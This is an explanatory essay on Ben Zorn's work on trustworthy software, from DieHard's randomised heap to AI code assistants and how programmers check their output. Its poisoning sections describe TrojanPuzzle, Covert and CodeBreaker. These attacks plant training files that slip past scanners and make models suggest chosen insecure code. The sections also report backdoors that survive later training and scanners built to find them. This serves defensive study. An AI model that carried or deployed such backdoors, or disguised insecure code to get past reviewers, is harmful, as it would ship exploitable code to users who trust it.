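# Ben Zorn on whether AI-assisted software can be trusted

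## DieHard and Zorn's earlier work on software reliability

Ben Zorn is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, who works on programming languages and on making software reliable and secure. *Vita* (Zorn, 2016) lists a 1989 doctorate from Berkeley, with a thesis on garbage collection (the automatic recovery of memory a program no longer uses), followed by a faculty post at the University of Colorado and a move to Microsoft in 1998. From 2012 Zorn helped run the Research in Software Engineering (RiSE) group, which had more than 30 researchers and developers. Microsoft Research now describes Zorn as a Partner Researcher and former co-manager of RiSE, "with a recent focus on artificial intelligence". In this recent work, Zorn and co-authors ask how far people can trust software that an AI system helped write or that depends on one while it runs.

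Much of it concerns code assistants, which use a large language model to suggest, write or change program code. The model's developers train it to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, including source code published by strangers. They may then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of data chosen for the job. When a programmer types part of a function or describes what the function should do, the model produces a likely continuation for the programmer to accept, edit or discard. This code is often correct, but the model picks up bad habits as well as good ones from its training data, and somebody still has to decide whether a suggestion is right. A program written this way may contain no AI. By contrast, some programs call a language model while they run, and Berger and Zorn (2024), in *AI Software Should be More Like Plain Old Software*, treat these as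 a separate kind of software.

For years before AI coding tools existed, Zorn worked on the mistakes people make in C and C++, and especially on what to do about programs already in use that still contain them.

### Memory errors and the oversized heap

C and C++ leave memory management largely to the programmer. A program allocates a block of memory from a region called the heap, uses it, and then "frees" it for reuse. Neither language checks that the program stays inside the block or stops using it after freeing it.

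In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a block of memory. If it reserves 8 bytes for a name and copies in 12, the last four overwrite whatever comes next. A dangling pointer is the address of a block that the program freed too early and still uses. Eventually the allocator, the code that assigns memory, gives that block to another part of the program, which overwrites data the program still needs. Either error can crash the program, silently corrupt its results or give an attacker a way in.

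Purify and Valgrind could already pinpoint memory errors, but they made programs 2 to 25 times slower, so people used them only in testing and found only the bugs that testing happened to trigger. Safe C compilers added checks that stopped the program at the first error. Other researchers kept programs running by dropping illegal writes and making up values for illegal reads, but could not guarantee that the results were still correct. In 2006, Berger and Zorn's *DieHard* proposed letting the program continue and calculating the probability that the error does no harm.

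DieHard approximates an imaginary computer with an infinite heap, where objects are infinitely far apart and the allocator never reuses a slot. On such a machine, an overflow never overwrites another object, and freeing an object too early has no effect. DieHard uses a heap M times larger than the program needs, where M is at least 2, and puts each object in a random place.

DieHard divides the heap into twelve regions, one for each power of two from 8 bytes to 16 kilobytes, and never lets a region become more than 1/M full. To place an object, it rounds the object's size up to the next power of two, picks a random slot in the matching region, and picks again if that slot is taken. With M = 2, this takes at most two tries on average. DieHard keeps its own records away from the objects, so an overflow is unlikely to corrupt them, and it uses those records to ignore requests to free a block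 twice or to free a block that never existed. A freed slot can be reused, but the next allocation will probably land somewhere else. DieHard doesn't need the program's source code because it takes over the calls that request and free memory.

### Several copies and a vote

DieHard can also run several copies of a program at once. Each copy receives the same input but uses different random numbers to place its objects in memory, so an overflow that destroys something important in one copy will probably land on empty space in another. DieHard collects the output in pieces of up to 4 kilobytes and compares them before releasing anything. If the outputs differ, it releases one that at least two copies share and shuts down the copies whose output differs from it. According to the paper, two matching copies are enough because two damaged copies with different layouts are unlikely to produce the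 same wrong output.

The paper's first theorem gives the probability of "masking" an overflow. Let H be the size of the heap, F the part that is free, O the number of objects' worth of memory that the overflow covers, and k the number of copies. Then

P = 1 − [1 − (F/H)^O]^k

The term (F/H)^O is the chance that the overflow lands only on free space in one copy, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of damage in that copy. Raising the result to the power k gives the chance of damage in every copy, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one copy is undamaged.

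If a heap is 7/8 free and an overflow covers one object, a single copy avoids damage with probability 7/8, or 87.5%. With three copies, the chance that all three are damaged is (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, so the probability that at least one is undamaged is 99.8%. The paper gives this as "greater than 99%".

But the vote requires at least two matching outputs, so one undamaged copy out of three is not enough unless a damaged copy happens to produce the right output anyway. The chance that at least two copies escape damage is (7/8)³ + 3 × (7/8)² × (1/8) = 490/512, or 95.7%. The theorem does not cover this event, and the gap between the two figures widens quickly as the heap fills up. The same arithmetic gives the following results for the three levels of fullness that the paper plots.

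| Share of heap free | One copy: unharmed | Three copies: at least one unharmed | Three copies: at least two unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/8 | 87.5% | 99.8% | 95.7% |
| 3/4 | 75.0% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| 1/2 | 50.0% | 87.5% | 50.0% |

The last row shows a region as full as M = 2 allows. At that point, the chance that at least two of three copies escape damage is no higher than the chance that a single copy does. The figures somewhat understate the chance of correct output, since a program may never read the damaged object again. Adding copies also helps, because the vote requires only two matching outputs, not a majority. With five copies and a half-full heap, at least two escape damage about 81% of the time. A failed vote is also somewhat useful, because the program halts instead of giving the user a wrong answer. Still, the theorem's figure overstates what the voting system guarantees.

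Berger and Zorn give a similar formula for dangling pointers. An object freed too soon survives unless an allocation takes its slot before the point where it should have been freed, so the odds depend on how many free slots there are. For an 8-byte object freed 10,000 allocations too soon, they put the chance of survival above 99.5%, with one copy of the program and the default settings. The default heap is 384 megabytes, which leaves at least two million free slots of that size, so 10,000 allocations are unlikely to take the object's slot.

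Comparing copies also exposes uninitialised reads, in which a program uses memory before putting anything in it. Random placement cannot hide these errors. DieHard fills new memory with random values that differ from copy to copy. If the program's output depends on those values, the copies all disagree and DieHard stops. Extra copies can make detection less likely, because each one adds a chance that two random values match. For a read of four bits, the probability of detection falls from 82% with three copies to 66.7% with four. For 16 bits, the loss is negligible.

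All these calculations treat one error at a time. They also model an overflow as a write to a random place in the heap, whereas real overflows mostly hit the next object.

### What the tests found

For the main experiment, Berger and Zorn deliberately introduced memory errors into espresso, a benchmark program that allocates memory heavily. They first freed half of its objects ten allocations too early. The program failed to finish any of ten runs with the ordinary Linux allocator but ran correctly in nine of ten with DieHard. They then made one allocation in a hundred slightly too small, so that the program would write past the end of the allocated memory. It crashed nine times and entered an infinite loop once with the ordinary allocator, but completed all ten runs with DieHard.

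They also tested DieHard on a real bug, an overflow that a malformed input could trigger in a version of Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages to speed up browsing. Squid crashed with both the ordinary allocator and a garbage collector. When a single copy ran under DieHard, the overflow had no effect. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one benchmark with artificial faults and one known bug, and the paper's case rests more on its mathematics than on its experiments.

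DieHard's effect on speed varied widely. On Linux, programs that allocate memory heavily ran 40% slower on average. Across SPECint2000, a standard set of general-purpose programs, the average slowdown was 12% according to the paper's results section but 8% according to its overview. One program in that set took more than twice as long because DieHard had scattered its data over too many pages of memory. On Windows XP, whose own allocator was slow, DieHard caused no slowdown on average. Running sixteen copies of a program on a sixteen-processor server took about 50% longer than running one.

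The more obvious drawback is memory use. The heap must be at least twice as large as the program needs, rounding sizes up to powers of two can waste as much again, and every additional copy needs its own heap. In the worst case, where a program uses objects of only one size, the reserved space could reach 12M times what the program uses, though reserved space that the program never touches adds little overhead in practice. *DieHard* (Berger and Zorn, 2007) later replaced the fixed heap with one that grows on demand.

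DieHard protects only the heap, so it does not guard against errors on the stack, where a program keeps its local variables. The voting version was more limited still, because it handled simple commands that read and write text but could not handle network traffic, changes to files or output that legitimately varies from run to run. The version without voting had more influence. Novark and Berger (2011), in *DieHarder*, call it the direct inspiration for the Fault-Tolerant Heap in Windows 7.

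### From surviving errors to repairing them

DieHard hides errors but leaves them in the program. *Exterminator*, by Novark, Berger and Zorn, uses the same randomness to find and fix them. It fills freed memory with a known random pattern. If the pattern changes, Exterminator saves a snapshot of the heap and compares it with snapshots from other copies or other runs. The layouts all differ, so damage that recurs at the same distance from the same object points to that object as the source. Exterminator then pads blocks that overflow and delays frees that come too early, without changing the source code. Users can merge the patches from their machines. The system added around 25% to running time and corrected real overflows in Squid and the Mozilla browser.

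*Samurai* (Pattabiraman, Grover and Zorn, 2008) relies on the programmer to mark the most important data, such as a bank balance, and to change it only through special operations. Samurai keeps extra copies of that data and restores the majority value if a stray write alters one of them. Everything else runs at full speed, and the overhead was often below 10%. Samurai cannot catch indirect damage. If an error corrupts an unprotected number and the program uses it to update the balance through the special operations, all of the copies will hold the wrong balance.

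### Proving that the error is not there

A decade after DieHard, Zorn was publicly arguing for a different approach, which was to build software from components that somebody has verified. He presented it in *Programming Languages and Technical Disruption* (Zorn, 2016), a keynote at PLDI, one of the main conferences on programming languages. On a slide headed "Trust, but Verify", he discusses a commercial scheme for certifying products' cybersecurity, based on patching, testing and code analysis, and asks whether anybody really knows how to provide such assurance. On another, he points out that a company that wants to cheat can hide a lot in 100 million lines of code. A slide on AI comes after the closing slide, so the audience may never have seen it. There he says the real risk is not knowing what software can or will do, and warns that testing may fail once a program's behaviour becomes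 complex enough.

Zorn developed the argument in a Microsoft Research podcast, *How Programming Languages Quietly Run the World with Dr. Ben Zorn* (2018). Engineers check aircraft software carefully, Zorn said, but almost all other software ships without certification, including the software in cheap connected gadgets that their owners will never update. A bug is very hard to fix once it reaches a router, so it is better to verify software before deploying it, by translating the program into mathematics and proving what it will and will not do. Because such proofs are expensive, Zorn proposed reusing verified code. Most people who write their own encryption code get it wrong, so experts should write it once, prove it correct and let everyone else use it.

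The example was Project Everest, which researchers at Microsoft, the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University began in 2016. Members of Zorn's group took part. The researchers wanted to replace the software behind HTTPS, the system that protects traffic between a browser and a website. OpenSSL, the best-known implementation, had recently had a memory error called Heartbleed that let outsiders read data from other people's computers. The researchers wanted to rule out that kind of error and also prove the much stronger claim that no eavesdropper could decrypt the messages. Zorn first called such software "fully verified", then said "fully" was too strong because the proofs cover chosen properties.

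Proofs of this size require a computer, and Everest relied on Z3, a Microsoft Research program that takes a set of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or reports that none exist. Given x > 3, y > 2 and x + y < 53, it might return x = 4 and y = 3. To check a program, a verifier can use Z3 to search for an input that would make the program break a rule. If no such input exists, the rule holds for every input, including those no tester would have thought of.

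*Project Everest*, a June 2026 retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes good but incomplete results. Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python all use the project's verified cryptography, and since 2021 Microsoft's Azure cloud has used its code to check the headers of every message on its virtual network. But the team never took on HTTPS itself or finished verifying its code for the TLS handshake, the exchange in which two computers agree on their keys, although a later project produced a verified implementation in another language. The whole collection has about 1.3 million lines of source. In its largest library of working code, some 245,000 lines of source and proof yield 135,000 lines of usable C and assembly. Zorn's case for reuse therefore holds up well for cryptography, where mathematics defines exactly what the code should do and millions of people need the same few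 routines, but it is harder to extend to a program that one company needs once.

DieHard requires much less, with no description of what the program should do and no effort from the programmer, but it offers only probabilistic protection against one family of errors. Zorn does not appear to have connected it with AI-written code in any public talk or interview, and neither the podcast nor the keynote slides mention it, so any such connection is an inference. One easy inference is that C code from an assistant would get the same protection against overflows as C code from a person, because DieHard works the same way whoever wrote the program.

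DieHard would not protect a program against faulty logic. Its copies keep their data in different places but run the same instructions, so if the code skips a password check, every copy skips it and the vote is unanimous. Berger and Zorn were inspired by N-version programming, in which separate programmers write the same program and the versions vote. That method can catch faulty logic as long as the programmers do not all make the same mistake, but AI assistants that learned from much the same public code may well make the same mistakes. A proof could catch the missing check if someone had specified that the check was required.

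## Insecure code learned from training data, by accident or by attack

Code assistants can pick up security flaws from public code, along with other bad habits. Zorn and five colleagues discuss this problem briefly in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), a paper about programming with language models. They warn that users may assume an insecure suggestion is safe and release it.

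The authors also doubted that the usual tests would reveal the problem. Benchmarks at the time ran a few unit tests on each function to check whether it gave the right output for certain inputs. OpenAI's Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, solved on average 47 of the 164 problems in one such benchmark, HumanEval, at the first attempt. Newer models do far better, but the criticism still applies because a function can pass every unit test and still let an attacker in.

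Sarkar and colleagues suggest three remedies but do not test them. Programmers can check generated code with the security tools they already use on human-written code. Model developers can remove low-quality repositories from the training data and fine-tune a model to produce known insecure patterns less often.

### How often current models write insecure code

The 2022 paper mentions an early study of Copilot that found insecure suggestions, but gives no rate. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, put that rate at about 40% of completions in security-relevant situations. They also tested six recent models as coding agents, which can read a project, write files and run their own code. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and asked the agents to write it again from a description of what it should do. Each vulnerability produced three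 tasks, in which the missing code was a function, a file or a large part of a repository, for 450 tasks in total. The descriptions never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

The agents' code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. But the best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security tests on only 25.1% of tasks, and the weakest on 16.4%. Agents that took more turns did not write safer code. The agents did worst on flaws that depended on a policy nobody had stated, and almost never avoided them.

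This does not mean that three-quarters of AI-written code is insecure, because every task comes from a place where the original code had a security flaw, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases. Other tests give very different results. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 wrote code that was both working and secure in 86.7% of attempts at 48 tasks. Asking for secure code raised the security score from 87.1% to 91.2%, but more of the code failed to work, so the combined score rose only to 87.9%. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average security pass rate of 56% for more than 100 models tested over four years, and 68% for the best of the 11 newest. Veracode sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

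These results all come from tasks that researchers chose. For published code, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 public GitHub files attributed to AI tools. The paper reports that 12.1% of files had at least one detectable flaw, though its wording leaves unclear whether that covers all the files or only the Python ones. The rate clearly depends heavily on the task, but insecure code remains common, especially when nobody asks for security.

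Coding agents can also copy these flaws from the project they are working on, not just learn them from training data. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 pairs of identical tasks in real C and C++ projects, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When it was insecure, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower. In a separate test with web applications, adding insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of working, secure solutions by only 3.4 points. Warning the agents about existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it.

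When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Cleaning the training data would not prevent this kind of copying, but a separate review might catch much of it.

### Poisoning the data on purpose

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. It happens before the model is in use, whereas prompt injection feeds hostile text to a model already in use. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai, Zorn and seven colleagues studied whether an attacker could use poisoning to make a code assistant suggest insecure code. They posted the paper in 2023 and published the final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Zorn does not seem to have discussed poisoning separately in a talk, essay or interview, so the findings and arguments here are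 the whole group's.

The attacker in the study is an outsider who can get code into the public repositories that a company collects to fine-tune a programming model. The attacker does not need to know how the model is built and can change only some of the data. The attacker wants a programmer working on a particular kind of task to receive a chosen piece of insecure code, accept it and release it. The study assumes that the programmer does little checking, and cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant introduced more vulnerabilities than people without one.

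A company could try to protect itself by scanning the training data and discarding any file that contains insecure code. Static analysis tools, which look for faults in a program's text without running it, can do this automatically. Scanning works against an earlier attack by Schuster and colleagues, in which the poisoned files openly contain the insecure code. For one of the flaws in the new study, an existing rule in the tool Semgrep found every such file.

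Aghakhani and colleagues found that scanning is not enough. They developed two attacks, Covert and TrojanPuzzle, whose poisoned files can pass static analysis but still teach a model to suggest the insecure code. TrojanPuzzle is also designed to evade a simple text search for that code. These attacks undermine one of the remedies from 2022, because a company has to recognise bad files before it can remove them.

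### What the poisoned models did

The experiments used two versions of CodeGen, a model family from Salesforce, with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160, or 0.2%, were poisoned. They ran a separate trial for each of four common flaws:

- cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another user's browser
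- path traversal, where a request reaches files outside the permitted folder
- unsafe deserialisation, where loading a data file can run an attacker's commands
- SQL injection, where a user's input changes what a database query does

For each flaw, the researchers took 40 real files kept out of the fine-tuning data, cut each one off just before a security-relevant line and asked the model to continue. They counted an attack as successful on a file if at least one of ten suggestions contained the exact insecure code the attacker wanted. The table shows the average over the four flaws and three rounds of fine-tuning. "Simple" is the paper's name for the earlier attack by Schuster and colleagues.

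| Model and fine-tuning data | Simple | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files (0.2% poisoned) | 41.9% | 41.3% | 20.4% |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files (0.1% poisoned) | 36.3% | 34.8% | 20.0% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files (0.2% poisoned) | 35.4% | 34.6% | 18.5% |

Covert did almost as well as Simple, so evading the scanner barely reduced the attack's success. TrojanPuzzle succeeded about half as often. Before any fine-tuning, the smaller model already produced the relevant kind of insecure code for 12.5% of the path traversal files, 2.5% of the SQL injection files, and none of the files for the other two flaws. That averages 3.75% across the four flaws, so TrojanPuzzle raised the rate roughly fivefold.

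All three attacks had most trouble with cross-site scripting. The insecure code for that flaw appeared only seven times in the 18,310 repositories the researchers collected, compared with 504 times for path traversal and 87 for unsafe deserialisation, where the attacks did best. The researchers suggest that it is harder to push a model towards code that is rare in its training data. If so, insecure code that people publish by accident also makes a deliberate attack easier.

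The success rates overstate the danger to a programmer who sees only one suggestion, because an attack counts as successful if even one of ten suggestions is insecure. The researchers also tried three settings for how varied the suggestions should be and reported the best result. TrojanPuzzle works only if the programmer's file already contains certain text. In the researchers' data, about 98% of the relevant files contained it for cross-site scripting, but only 37% did for SQL injection. The conference reviewers raised the limited success rate and the restriction to certain flaws. The researchers accepted these points but said they expected stronger attacks to follow.

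A company probably would not notice the poisoning from the model's general performance, because the poisoned models predicted ordinary code about as well as before. After three rounds of fine-tuning, the small poisoned models solved 14.6% of HumanEval problems within 50 attempts, compared with 17.7% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. The poisoned versions of the larger model did better than the clean version, solving about 34.5% compared with 31.7%.

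The researchers also tried to repair poisoned models with fine-pruning, which removes the parts of a network that clean data hardly activates and then trains the rest on clean data. They tested it only on path traversal. After they removed 4% of the units in certain layers and trained for ten more rounds, TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell from 55% to 25%, and Simple's from 80% to 55%. The models also became slightly worse at programming.

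This method needs clean data, which the company may not have. When the researchers put ten poisoned files among the 10,000 used for the repair, three rounds of training did not reduce TrojanPuzzle's success, but ten rounds brought it down to 25%.

### Whether larger models are safer

The models in *TrojanPuzzle* were tiny by present standards, and they were poisoned during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, the much larger first stage of training. The results are only slight evidence of how the attack scales. It worked about as well when the researchers doubled the clean data and kept the same 160 poisoned files, and slightly worse against the larger model.

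Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere ran a much larger study of how the amount of clean training data affects poisoning. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

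The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This agrees with the smaller test in *TrojanPuzzle*, and together the two studies are evidence against the idea that enough clean data will make poisoned examples ineffective.

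Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 files would make a modern assistant write insecure code. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour.

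Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested that later stage. They planted a harmful action during the pretraining of models with up to 4 billion parameters, and it survived clean later training. The attack worked better on larger models, whereas in *TrojanPuzzle* the larger model was slightly harder to attack. But the planted action was always the same, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant something more flexible this way, such as a habit of adding subtle flaws suited to each project. *TrojanPuzzle* does not answer this either, because each of its attacks aimed at one particular piece of insecure code.

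### Finding the poison afterwards

A company that cannot be sure its training data is clean can examine the finished model. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) built CodeScan, which does this without access to the model's internals. CodeScan gives the model many harmless pieces of unfinished code and looks for a structure that recurs in the answers. It then uses another language model to check whether that structure is insecure.

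Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan against Simple, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and a newer attack called CodeBreaker, mostly on models with about 7 billion parameters. CodeScan detected every poisoned model in the main test and wrongly flagged 7.41% of clean ones. The experiments also suggest that these attacks work on larger models than those tested in *TrojanPuzzle*, though the poisoned share of the data was also higher, at 1% to 5%.

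CodeScan's main weakness is that its user must name the kinds of flaw to look for, so an attacker who chose a flaw missing from the user's list could escape detection. The tests covered three kinds, and TrojanPuzzle could not be used with one of them.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no such list. Poisoned models tend to reveal parts of the data that poisoned them, and the scanner uses this to search a model for hidden triggers. However, it needs the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a model available only as an online service. Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and that it has more difficulty with triggers that produce insecure code, because the output varies.

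Another defence is to check code when the assistant suggests it. Aghakhani and colleagues leave this out of their evaluation because an attacker need not plant a security flaw. A cloud company, for example, could poison a model to favour its own libraries over a rival's, and a security scanner would find no flaw to report. This is a good argument for defences against poisoning itself, but checks on suggestions can still catch insecure code. The Semgrep rule that found the openly poisoned files should also flag the same insecure call in a programmer's own work, however the model learned it.

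CodeBreaker makes these checks less dependable because it disguises the suggested code itself to get past both static analysis and checkers based on GPT-4. In tests by Yan and colleagues, newer models such as GPT-5 detected some of the disguised code that had got past GPT-4.

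## How programmers check code that an AI suggests

Security scanners find only the kinds of fault they have rules for, so programmers have to find the rest. This checking is a main subject of the 2022 paper Zorn wrote with Sarkar and colleagues. The group reviewed earlier usability studies, most with 14 to 31 participants, and ran no new experiment. They also read six blog posts and ten online discussions in which programmers described using GitHub Copilot and similar tools.

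Accounts like these can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for in a laboratory, but not how common those problems are, because people who post about a tool tend to have strong feelings about it. They are also weak evidence about speed, since many programmers wrote that the tools saved them a lot of time but the usability studies found no strong effect. In one of those studies, by Vaithilingam and colleagues, 24 people tried both Copilot and ordinary autocomplete. They more often failed to finish tasks with Copilot and were not significantly faster, yet 19 of them preferred it.

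### From writing code to checking it

The paper's main finding is that checking code becomes "a major bottleneck" when a tool produces the code in seconds. Programmers spend less time writing and more time reading and debugging code they did not write. They have to work out how a suggested function behaves after accepting it, rather than while writing it themselves.

The mistakes are also unfamiliar. Several programmers described code that looked right even on a fairly careful reading but contained logic errors they would never have made themselves. One lost time to a bug because Copilot had suggested the field name `accessTokenSecret` instead of `accessSecret`. Knowing where people usually go wrong helps less with errors like these, and it can lead the programmer to look in the wrong place.

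Some programmers coped by accepting only suggestions of a line or so. Others turned off automatic suggestions and asked for one when they thought it would help, but they then had to keep judging whether it was worth asking. Barke and colleagues, whose study the paper reviews, watched 20 programmers use Copilot and found that long suggestions interrupted those who already knew what they wanted to write, while those still exploring a problem used suggestions for ideas.

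Not everyone found checking a burden. One commenter said reading code is much quicker than writing it, and many valued the tools for repetitive code and unfamiliar libraries.

### Search, compilation and pair programming

Sarkar and colleagues compare AI assistance with three older ways of getting help, and find that none of them describes it well.

An AI assistant, like a web search, takes a request in ordinary language and returns results that the programmer must evaluate and adapt. But a web search also finds other people's discussions, explanations and warnings, and usually shows where a piece of code came from. The assistants of 2022 returned only code and comments, without showing their source.

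An assistant also resembles a compiler, which translates a program into lower-level instructions that a computer can run. Programmers can rely on a compiler without reading its output because the translation is almost always correct, but they must understand and check the code an assistant generates. The same request may produce different code each time, and the assistants of 2022 had no equivalent of a compiler's error messages to help the programmer improve the request. Requests also vary in detail much more than any one programming language allows, from a sentence describing a whole application to step-by-step instructions.

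GitHub advertised Copilot as "your AI pair programmer". In pair programming, one person types while the other thinks about the overall design. An assistant could do the typing, but the programmer still has to check individual statements. Research suggests that pairs do well mainly because they have to explain their decisions to each other and because neither wants to waste the other's time. An assistant provided neither benefit. In a small experiment by Imai, programmers wrote more lines with Copilot than with a human partner, but later deleted more of them.

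Some of these differences have narrowed since 2022. Assistants can now search the web and link to what they find, and coding agents can run a program, read the error messages and try again. But the contrast with compilers, which matters most for trust, remains because nobody can yet assume that an assistant's output correctly translates the request.

### What each kind of check would find

A small invented example shows why checking is hard. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers, and the assistant suggests this Python code:

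```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the item halfway along, which is correct for a list of odd length. A list of even length has two middle values, and the median is normally their average, but the function returns the larger one.

| Input | Function returns | Correct median |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
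| 1, 2, 2, 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

Reading three lines takes less than a minute. Because the lines themselves look correct, the reader will find the fault only by remembering the rule for even lengths and noticing that the code has no case for it.

Running the function once takes seconds but may not reveal the fault. If the programmer tries 3, 1, 2, the answer is correct. For 1, 2, 3, 4, the function wrongly returns 3, but that looks plausible to anyone who has not worked out the median beforehand.

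Testing takes a few minutes because the programmer has to choose several lists and work out the right answer for each. An even-length list exposes the fault only if its two middle values differ, so 1, 2, 2, 9 would not help. The programmer can rerun the tests whenever the code changes. If the assistant also writes the tests, it may repeat its mistake and give 3 as the right answer.

A proof would cover every possible list, but it would take the most work, because someone has to define the median precisely and know how to use a verification tool. With the usual definition, the proof would fail, and the tool might return the list 0, 1 as a counterexample. But if the definition requires only that at least half of the values be no larger than the median and at least half no smaller, the faulty function meets it for every non-empty list. The proof would then succeed without showing that the function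 computes the usual median.

### People who are not programmers

Most people who program are not professional programmers. They are accountants, scientists or journalists who write spreadsheet formulas to get something done. Sarkar and colleagues expected them to gain the most from AI assistance but also to have the most trouble checking its suggestions.

In one study, 20 data analysts used GridBook, a spreadsheet that turns requests in plain English into formulas. The analysts could see the request, the formula and the result, but mostly judged the formula by "eyeballing" the result. They found the formulas hard to understand, even when they knew the formula language. Untrained users may also overestimate how accurate the AI is, and are unlikely to notice that code is insecure or slow. For a one-off calculation, they may not want to see any code.

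Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Co-audit*, proposed tools to help users check AI output. They call checking with such a tool "co-audit", whether or not the tool itself uses AI. Zorn is one of the paper's twelve authors, all from Microsoft Research, and the paper grew out of a one-day workshop there. In co-audit, the user writes a prompt, receives a response and audits it. The user may find that the response is wrong, or that they asked for the wrong thing.

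They describe two prototypes for spreadsheets. The first generates code from a request, then translates the code back into plain steps that the user can edit. For example, it might translate the code for "calculate average monthly sales" into an instruction to divide the sales column by 12. If each row held a single month's sales, the user would see at once that the tool had misunderstood. The second prototype, ColDeco, splits a calculation into intermediate columns and groups rows that the code handles the same way, so the user can inspect a few from each group.

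The first approach could help with the median function, because someone who reads "take the item halfway along" might ask what happens when no item is exactly halfway. ColDeco's row groups would probably help less, since the faulty code treats lists of odd and even length the same way.

The paper also lists ten design principles. The first is not to rely only on a language model to check itself. Its example is a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT wrongly said they were, and a judge fined the lawyer. Other principles are to direct people's attention to the likeliest errors, to involve a second person and to make sure that checking is worth the time it takes. Gordon and colleagues call the list preliminary, and it rests more on discussion and examples than on experiments. They also warn that co-audit tools could make people overconfident and would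 have to handle far more output than people could check unaided.

### Whether AI saves time overall

The best-known test of whether AI saves programmers time is a randomised trial from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was, most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

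Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of time saved, including those in the accounts Sarkar and colleagues collected.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That is about 13 minutes of the longer task, which does not explain the whole delay, although some debugging of AI code may have counted as ordinary debugging. Becker and colleagues also cite the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' size, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They caution that AI might well save time in smaller or less familiar projects.

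METR's earlier finding that AI slowed developers down is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. They probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR concluded that AI was probably saving developers time by early 2026, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

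Later estimates are higher but no more reliable. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and according to O'Reilly, they reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository, using AI models to estimate how long the work would take an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours.

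Checking can be the bottleneck even when AI saves time, so faster work is not evidence against the 2022 finding. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two to check without AI, but one hour to write and one and a half to check with it. The total falls from eight hours to two and a half, but checking grows from a quarter of the work to 60% of it.

### Reviewing whole changes

In 2022, a programmer usually checked a few suggested lines at a time. An agent can now write a whole change and submit it as a pull request, which somebody normally reviews before it becomes part of the project. A colleague who never saw the original request therefore does much of the checking.

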